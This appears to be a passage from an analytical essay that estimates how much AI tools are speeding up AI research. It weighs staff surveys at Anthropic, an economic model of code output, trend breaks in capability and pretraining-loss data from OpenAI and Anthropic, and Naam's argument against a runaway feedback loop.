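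Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, partly from talking to Anthropic employees and using the model. Greenblatt believed that employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the strict figure closer to 1.5. One reader complained that Greenblatt would probably reject any survey result, however high. The complaint is partly fair, because Greenblatt's alternative estimate also rests on impressions, gathered less systematically than the survey's. But Greenblatt did say what would count as better evidence, and promised to shorten those forecasts if it showed a higher uplift.

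The two sides may disagree less than it appears. Anthropic described the figure as uplift "on individual tasks" and concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Respondents to METR's survey reported about half to two thirds as much gain in value as in speed. If Anthropic's employees answered about speed, the same correction would reduce their 4 to between roughly 1.9 and 2.7. The developers in METR's first trial also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for that as well gives an uplift between about 1.3 and 1.8, with Greenblatt's 1.55 near the middle. Neither correction necessarily holds for Anthropic's staff or for a much better model, so this shows only that a reported 4 and a true 1.55 are compatible.

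On a podcast in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant a speedup in overall progress, his estimate corresponds to an uplift of about 1.4 to 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. The median employee in Anthropic's survey that month reported an uplift of 2.

### Better questions

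Both METR and Greenblatt want future surveys to define the quantity they ask about. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also suggests surveying managers and people who study productivity, who are closer to being experts on whether AI tools are worth their cost. Greenblatt would prefer to survey employees who fully understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and would like an outside organization to question them. After the February review, METR asked Anthropic to use a larger sample and neutral wording, and to let respondents give any percentage.

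Surveying more researchers reduces chance variation, but if most of them give minor work such as dashboards as much weight as more important work, a thousand answers will be as inflated as a hundred. A few well-informed respondents avoid that mistake, but they may share a view of where AI is heading that affects their estimates. A company could combine the two approaches by giving everyone a short survey and interviewing a smaller group at length about how they reached their estimates.

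In the short survey, respondents could first list what they finished that week, which of those things they would have done without AI, and how long equally valuable work would have taken them without it. They would then estimate how much faster AI was making the company's algorithms improve with the same computers, and explain their answer so that readers could see whether they had allowed for compute. Everyone would use the same baseline, such as no AI at all. METR also sees promise in combining careful questions with data on how people spend their time.

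Asking the same people the same questions each year would be especially useful, because if they always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth in their answers will still be right. METR wants to repeat its survey partly for this reason, and partly to compare people's forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. It has also considered attaching a real consequence to the question about giving up AI, by taking respondents' AI tools away for a month with some probability. That would give respondents a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost their tools would learn something about working without them.

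Even if researchers reported their own speedups accurately, the company's progress multiplier would remain uncertain. Researchers can report that they finish twice as much valuable work, but few can see how long everyone's experiments wait for computers, or whether a colleague would have found the same idea a month later. METR points out that individual estimates also miss changes in how a company organizes its work, and research that AI carries out by itself. Estimates will miss more of this AI-only research as agents take on whole projects, because an agent's independent result doesn't make any particular employee faster.

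## Inferring speedup from how much code is produced

A company's codebase is a dated record of what people produced, so it doesn't rely on their impressions as surveys do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged 8 times as much finished code into the company's shared codebase per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The figure is still informative, because the amount of code people choose to produce depends both on how fast they can write it and on how useful they find it.

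Anthropic's article measures the eightfold rise in output per engineer against 2021 to 2025 in its introduction, but against 2024 in its main text. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the two baselines differ only because of 2025, when output started to climb and reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter. Even if it had been that high all year, the five-year average would be only 1.3 times the old level, and eight times that average would be about ten times the 2024 level. The main text is probably right, since the eightfold figure belongs to the same series as the 2.5.

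Anthropic also attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but the figure is the total merged code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. A few people running many agents could therefore account for much of the increase in this average.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa published an analysis, whose title begins "Because 8 ≈ e²", of what the eightfold figure implies about researcher uplift. Let *k* be the share of research time that went to coding before AI, and *M* the factor by which code output has risen. If AI speeds up nothing except coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula, applied here to coding and other work, gives an uplift of

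$$U = M^{k}$$

Kwa assumes that coding was half of the job, which makes the uplift the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1, and nobody knows the true value. If research needs code and thinking in nearly fixed proportions, the extra code might seem to be worth much less. Kwa therefore uses the more general CES model, in which *v* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding:

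$$U = \left[k\,v^{\sigma-1} + (1-k)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{v^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

With *M* fixed at 8, each elasticity implies a different coding speed but almost the same uplift.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
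| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, AI makes coding 23 times as fast, but extra code soon stops being useful. Researchers cut coding from half of their week to a sixth and spend the saved time on everything else. In the bottom row, code can replace a lot of other work, so researchers spend five sixths of their week on it, and a speedup of about 5 is enough to produce 8 times as much code. Very fast coding and very useful code would together give a huge uplift, but that combination doesn't fit the data. At an elasticity of 2, people who could code 23 times as fast would have produced about 45 times as much code, rather than 8.

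The close agreement is partly luck. For a small change in the elasticity, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to

$$-\ln M + \frac{(\ln M)^2}{2}$$

This is zero when *M* is *e*², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close. If code output doubles again, to 16 times the old level, the same range of elasticities will give uplifts of 3.2 to 4.9.

For the same reason, Kwa prefers to measure code output rather than coding speed. If Anthropic had instead reported that an hour of coding produced 8 times as much code, the uplift could have been anything from 2.2 to 4.5, because coding speed doesn't measure how people changed their use of time.

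Kwa also finds very low elasticities implausible, because at 0.3 the model implies that coding is about 114 times as fast and that people now spend 3.5% of their time on it. But this argument assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Someone who is sure that code can't replace thinking could conclude from the same eightfold rise that Anthropic's staff are writing more code than their research needs.

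### When AI speeds up easy code more

So far the model treats all code alike. In practice AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a script that draws a chart, than with code that could ruin an expensive training run. In a second version of the model, Kwa sets the speedup for high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code and treats the two kinds as poor substitutes for each other.

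If low-stakes and high-stakes code each used to take half of the coding time, the eightfold rise in code implies a speedup of about 23 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Most of the new lines are then low-stakes, so the total value of the code rises only about sixfold, and the uplift is 2.49. When Kwa raises the low-stakes share of coding time from 30% to 90%, the uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33.

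That range understates the uncertainty. Kwa reports that changing how easily one kind of code can replace the other moves the two ends by 17% and 11%, which widens the range to roughly 2.1 to 3.1. The cube root is also a guess. If AI didn't speed up high-stakes code at all, and each kind again took half the coding time, the same equations would give an uplift of about 1.8. Kwa considers a case this extreme unlikely because Anthropic's staff now write very little code by hand, so AI must be saving them some time on the difficult parts. But supervising AI can take up much of the time it saves on typing, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

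### Why the code may be worth less than it seems

Both versions use the eightfold rise without adjusting it. The first problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they used AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives about a 4.4-fold rise, for which the second version of the model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

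The timing of the increase makes Kwa doubt that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of 2. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that climb, and the later models don't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. This is a good argument, but the evidence that later models aren't much wordier is anecdotal. Kwa also points out that the faster people produce code, the less of it they can read, and unread code may grow more bloated.

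Counting finished changes gives a lower figure than counting lines. Anthropic's engineers were merging 67% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for merging) per day, according to *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, a product announcement from early 2026. This figure may not have the same baseline as the 2.5-fold rise in lines, but if it does, the average pull request had become 1.5 times as long. The extra length could be padding, or people could be making bigger changes at once.

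Even concise code may be of little use. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If people spend their time sensibly, such code must have some value, but it can be very little. If someone spends an hour on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, each line need only be worth a 25th as much as an ordinary line for the hour to be worthwhile. A codebase could contain a lot of code like this.

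In a 2025 exchange on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt argued that productivity would rise much less than AI's share of the code suggests, partly because some of that code is easy to produce and has little value. A reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's code would have had to fall a long way, even though developers at good companies still vet what they submit. But well-written code can still add little to research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they didn't move AI research forward by four years. Anthropic's count also includes code from people who work on products, and Kwa acknowledges that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs.

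In software generally, writing much more code doesn't necessarily mean delivering much more that people want. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who reported that coders created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, while full software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise at all. Research doesn't need customers, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's extra code was wasted, but the increase in files would have been a poor guide to the increase in releases.

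Researchers may also spend more time coding than is good for their research, because coding has become fun. Suppose AI makes coding 5 times as fast, and researchers raise the share of their week they spend on it from 50% to 80%. They produce 8 times as much code, but have only two fifths as much time for everything else. In the Cobb-Douglas model their uplift is 1.8, whereas it would have been 2.2 if they had kept to their old schedule. An analyst who saw only the code would infer 2.8. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets better, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

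### The assumption that coding was half the job

Kwa assumed that coding took half of research time because this was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and kept the share fixed for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. This choice affects the estimated uplift far more than the elasticity does. The eightfold rise implies an uplift of exactly 2 if coding took a third of research time, and 4 if it took two thirds. The table applies Kwa's first formula to these three shares, with different corrections to the amount of code.

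| Correction to the eightfold figure | Code output after correction | Uplift if coding was a third of the job | If half | If two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Code 1.22 times as long | 6.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Code 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Code 2.57 times as long | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Code 1.5 times as long, and about half of it nearly worthless | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

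The last row comes from Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, who disagreed with Kwa about how much to conclude from the code figure. Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks the argument for it fails after two moderate corrections. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about which people the figure covers, and thinks no single metric will fully capture the early days of self-acceleration.

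Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably raised researcher uplift at Anthropic above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. For the true value to be lower, at least one of the problems with the code would have to be very large, and AI would have to help little with the rest of the job. The calculation includes only AI's help with coding, so if AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

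The evidence supports a wider range of uplifts than Kwa's central estimate suggests. The corrections for length and usefulness multiply, so moderate values of both can bring the uplift below 2. The share of time that went to coding is also a guess. With Rush's corrections and half the time going to coding, the uplift is 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt estimated in April by other means. The eightfold figure makes it hard to believe that AI was barely helping Anthropic's researchers, but we can't tell from it whether their uplift was 1.5 or 3.

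### Why Anthropic could still be well short of a doubling

Anthropic's own statements sound much more modest. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Mythos Preview (a document about the model's abilities and risks) that AI was speeding up its overall progress by less than a factor of two. Kwa also quotes a stronger statement, that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace, and dates it to April, but that wording appears in the system card for the next frontier model, Claude Mythos 5, from about June. In the same card, Anthropic adds that the acceleration is concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgment.

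Kwa explains that the two sides are probably measuring different things, since Kwa estimates researcher uplift and Anthropic estimates overall progress. If we use Greenblatt's labor exponent and assume that algorithms supply half of all progress, a researcher uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about a third faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that it doesn't equate doubling the code each person can write with doubling the rate of progress.

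On the same assumptions, doubling overall progress requires an uplift of about 7.4. Kwa's first formula implies that code output would have to rise about 55-fold if AI helped only with coding. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because even an uplift of 3.5, which Kwa treats as enough to reach Anthropic's threshold, would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding work. Anthropic could therefore automate nearly all of its programming before the threshold applied.

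Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with Kwa's estimate, but equally compatible with an uplift of 1.5. The statement is based on internal measures, most of which Anthropic keeps private for competitive reasons.

### Data that would narrow the estimate

The most useful missing fact is how researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now. The earlier figures would replace the assumption that they spent half their time coding. A fall in coding time since then would suggest a low elasticity, and a rise would suggest a high one. METR asked about this in its survey of technical workers, but the respondents were a mixed group who already had AI, not Anthropic's researchers before 2025. Anthropic might be able to reconstruct the earlier figures from calendars and editor logs, although it would have to decide whether reviewing an agent's code counts as coding.

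Anthropic could easily measure wordiness by taking samples of code from before and after AI, having a model delete every line the code doesn't need to work, and comparing how much is left. It could also separate research code from product code, and publish the median contributor's output along with the average. The median matters because the formula gives diminishing returns to code, so the average uplift depends on how output is spread across staff. If nine tenths of the staff produced 4 times as much as before and the rest 44 times, average output would still be 8 times the old level, but the average uplift would be about 2.5 instead of 2.8.

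Another approach is to estimate how much work each change represents instead of counting its lines. The research organization Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose code is public. For every merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work.

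Epoch AI adapted the method from METR's (2026) analysis of coding transcripts, where it performed reasonably well. A model's time estimates were usually within a factor of 2 or 3 of people's on 34 samples. Such estimates should be less sensitive to padding than line counts, but like survey answers about speed, they would still overvalue unnecessary work. The company would therefore also have to ask the people who use the code which parts their research needed.

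## Looking for acceleration in published capability and efficiency data

Surveys, experiments and counts of code start with the people doing the research, but analysts can also start with the results. They fit a trend to a published measure of AI progress, look for a change in slope, and then ask how much of the change AI caused. Fitting the trend needs only public data, so no company has to cooperate. But converting this observed acceleration into a progress multiplier takes information that companies rarely publish.

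### Finding a change in slope

Let *y* be the measure of progress and *t* the date. Until a break at *t*₀, progress follows a straight line. At the break, the line can jump, and from then on it can be steeper:

$$y = \begin{cases} y_0 + bt & \text{if } t < t_0 \\ y_0 + bt + J + d\,(t-t_0) & \text{if } t \ge t_0 \end{cases}$$

Here *J* is a one-time step and (*b* + *d*)/*b* is the observed acceleration. A formula with more parameters always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. Accurate predictions for models left out of the fit are stronger evidence.

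Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, compared its predictions with the next six months of releases, then added a model and repeated this. The best predictor on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of math tests used one line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to an exact rate.

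WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. Still, the measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and math, where computers can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest. Other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

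AI assistance explains little of this speedup. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and when the AI 2027 forecasters asked researchers late that year to estimate the progress multiplier, the median answer was 1.15. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, says the ECI began accelerating at least 18 months before AI coding tools made a difference to researchers. The best-documented acceleration in AI progress therefore seems to have come mainly from a new way of training models.

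Popst also suspects that speedups of this kind are temporary, because companies are scaling up the new methods from a very low base. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and earns rewards for good answers. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If it raises that ratio tenfold a year, it will use equal amounts for both after two years. From then on, the compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing at the old pace unless the company's total compute does too.

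### What one unit of progress means

Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the scale used. If the longest task a model can handle grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings, at one per year. Each common measure of progress involves a similar choice of scale.

| Yardstick | One unit | How the scale can mislead |
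|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | A halving of the training compute needed for a given result | The size of the gain depends on the size of the model |
| ECI | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) | A point may take more research at 150 than at 130 |
| Time horizon | A doubling of the length of task a model can complete | Going from 1 hour to 2 may be harder or easier than going from 100 to 200 |
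| Pretraining loss | A fixed drop in the average penalty for poor predictions | Equal drops need ever larger increases in compute |

Epoch AI's math index, which it scaled to match the ECI, shows what such an index corrects. It assumes that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a question with *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and another to 88%. Someone who plotted raw scores would see progress slow down, from a gain of 23 percentage points to one of 15, although ability had risen by the same amount each time.

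The index can't correct for noise in the scores. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. The interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from 151.3 to 155.1, a width equal to about three months of progress at that rate. This makes it hard to date a break in the trend precisely or to recognize one from a single release.

People who agree on the time-horizon data can still disagree about the size of an acceleration. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, models from 2024 onward fit a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This change roughly triples the yearly growth factor, from 3.3 to about 10, but only doubles the number of doublings per year.

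ErnestScribbler found the trend in horizons robust in a reanalysis, but identified one possible error that could change its slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, those experts' faster times would make the tasks look too short, and horizons would appear to grow too slowly. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

### How fast is normal?

Any claim of acceleration compares progress with a normal speed, and estimates of that speed for algorithmic progress differ a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, though, that look close. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold, and Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold.

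The agreement is weaker if better data doesn't count as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Without the data improvements, it is only 1.24-fold a year.

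Suppose a laboratory announces that its algorithms now improve tenfold a year. The table shows how large an acceleration this would be over different baselines.

| Normal yearly progress | Doublings a year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold (Patel and Han, models only) | 0.3 | 11 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han, models and data) | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2.8-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 2 | 1.7 |
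| 10-fold (the highest estimates that include later training stages) | 3.3 | 1 |

Most of these comparisons would be unfair, because the laboratory's figure and the baseline would measure different things. Patel and Han's figures in particular may not apply to large models. They point out that clean data helps small models unusually strongly, and that better model designs have been valuable mainly for making larger training runs possible. But if a laboratory announces a single number without its method, readers have to choose a baseline themselves.

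Even within one company, the measured efficiency gain depends on how the company calculates it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 100 units of compute in 2025 and another with 300 units in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 1,000 units to match the newer model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But some algorithms help more in larger models. If the company ran the new algorithms on only 100 units, the old ones might need just 250 to match the result, which would make the new ones 2.5 times as efficient. A company that suddenly scales up its training can therefore appear to have sped up its algorithmic research when it has only bought more chips. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their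 progress every few months.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids many of the problems with benchmarks, since models never reach a perfect score. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average penalty for its predictions on text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

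where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another name for this is log-perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that such prediction is the source of the intelligence that other training methods put to use, and that developers should adopt the loss as a shared measure. To start this off, Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, at the cost of showing competitors where the company stood.

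The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

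*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

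The choice of scale doesn't explain the acceleration. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls as a power of compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%, successive increases would take it from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. Steady growth in compute would therefore give a curve that slowly flattens, but OpenAI's curve got steeper. The acceleration would be somewhat more than sevenfold if we measured it in doublings of effective compute for pretraining.

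The factor of seven is still not a progress multiplier, because it compares 2026 with OpenAI's own past, which was unusually slow. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as METR's first line falls in total. If METR had started the line at GPT-4, the early slope would have been close to zero and the ratio enormous.

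A pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration could have happened without help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Suppose people's research steadily produces enough ideas to lower the loss by 0.05 a year, but the laboratory can't get a large training run to work for two years. In the third year it succeeds and applies all three years of ideas together, so the loss falls by 0.15. The slope goes from zero to nearly what METR measured, even though the research never sped up and the multiplier stayed at 1. METR doesn't rule this out, and gw thinks its report should have discussed it.

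Making a model larger can also lower its loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already reached that level by using more compute.

The loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, with the reasoning model o3, which scored 149 with about the same loss. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and doesn't appear in the record. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much the loss misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast over time as it did among the best models overall (95% interval, 35% to 75%). Ivanov doesn't know whether the same is true of the leading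 companies' models.

The most puzzling result is that other measures don't show the break. METR's slope implies that the loss fell more between February and November 2026 than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so capabilities should have risen noticeably faster. But Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the ECI or the capability index that Kinniment and colleagues built for METR. In a research note on December 5, METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, so the two kinds of progress may have alternated. This fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, though METR presents it only as a possibility.

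Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same text, the average loss per token would rise by about 5% with no change in the model. That would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

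Anthropic's data make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artifact. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stopped falling. Loss fell faster at two companies with different data and histories, so the acceleration in pretraining is probably real. But both companies were also buying far more compute, and the curves alone can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better research, or research done by people alone from research done with AI.

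### Was Mythos Preview a step or a new slope?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads Mythos Preview's score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as about 161 and Opus 4.6's as about 153. That is a gain of about 8 points in two months, compared with fewer than 3 at the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year.

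Anthropic fitted a trend with a break, and the change in slope depended heavily on where it put the break. The slope became 1.86 times as steep with a break at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep with a break at Opus 4.6. Almost no models other than Mythos Preview come after the later break, so the 4.28 figure depends almost entirely on one surprising model.

A single data point can't distinguish the formula's step *J* from a steeper slope *d*, so telling them apart requires a later model's score. If Mythos Preview reflected a one-time step of about 5 points, an equally ambitious model six months later should score about 169. If Anthropic had moved to a new slope of 8 points every two months, that model should score about 185.

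Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored right on the old trend. This is only weak evidence for a one-time jump rather than a steeper trend, because Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the AECI data that METR published in November, and a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted well. METR had argued against a jump alone, so there may have been both a jump and a steeper trend afterward.

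The model's size is an obvious explanation for the jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can bring future capabilities forward by training an unusually large model early, but it can't keep increasing size at that rate. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Greenblatt's guess for the model's training compute is about what the long-run industry trend would predict. The compute may or may not have been a large increase for Anthropic.

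Todd also considers three other explanations: that the result was a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, that models had learned general skills for long tasks, and that AI had sped up Anthropic's research. A research speedup would explain the result only if progress had become about three times as fast. Todd thinks researcher uplift was about 1.6, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Todd finds a fluke or a larger training run most plausible.

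Anthropic interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that they had made the advances it could identify without significant help from the models of the time. This is direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details secret, and interviews are better for finding out who had an idea than how much sooner the experiments finished because AI wrote the code. Todd's arithmetic covers that indirect help as well, and it also points to a small effect.

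OpenAI's earlier speedup gives a broader reason to doubt that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compares the ECI trends of individual companies. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale training in reasoning later. This explanation has to account for why Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, even though it had reasoning models by early 2025. Still, the comparison shows that one company's catching up can easily look like the start of a feedback loop.

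### Naam's case against a runaway

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) disputes that this self-improvement will run away. Naam argues that the data show no runaway acceleration, that even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

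On the simplest reading, each improvement in AI then leads to only a tenth or a fifth as much further improvement. The effects shrink at every round, and the total comes to

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

times the original improvement, where *s* is the strength of the loop. With *s* at 0.1 or 0.2, the total is 1.11 or 1.25. AI's help would add something to every advance people made, but it would never take off by itself.

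This conclusion depends on how quickly research gets harder. In the models Davidson describes, a fully automated loop with a fixed amount of hardware keeps accelerating if the return to research is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Even the low end of Tadepalli's range for that return, 0.45, is more than twice Naam's figure, if the two measure the same thing. But Tadepalli's estimate leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it would weaken the loop and narrow the gap between the two estimates. Naam's estimate could be right, but it is at the pessimistic end of a very uncertain range.

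Naam's claim about acceleration has held up less well. It was published in September 2026, before OpenAI released its loss record and METR its assessment of Anthropic. Naam had earlier converted Mythos Preview's score to the public version of the ECI and got a less impressive result, which some took to mean that the model was on trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that at least one older model's score in that conversion didn't match the public figure. More fundamentally, changing the units of a scale stretches or shifts every score alike, so it can't remove a bend in Anthropic's own series. Mythos Preview can be on trend for the industry and still be a leap for Anthropic, if Anthropic had been behind.

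Naam's point about resources is also weaker evidence about the multiplier than it seems. A company that needs ever more AI assistance just to hold its pace has an observed acceleration of 1 but a high multiplier, like the slowing laboratory described earlier. Naam argues well that steady progress is not a runaway, but the argument that AI contributes little is much weaker.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wrote in an introduction that the case rests on many assumptions and that we will have to wait and see. Smith also doubted that the debate matters much in practice, because he thinks AI is improving so fast that it will probably become far better than humans at most things even without runaway acceleration. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

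### What it would take to identify AI's contribution

Take a laboratory whose effective compute used to double four times a year and now doubles eight times. Its accounts might look like this, in doublings a year:

| Source of progress | Earlier | Now, if it had no AI | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better algorithms and data | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Observed acceleration is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and the progress multiplier is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Outsiders can estimate the totals in the first and last columns from public results. To split these totals, they need to know the company's training compute, including how much goes to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning.

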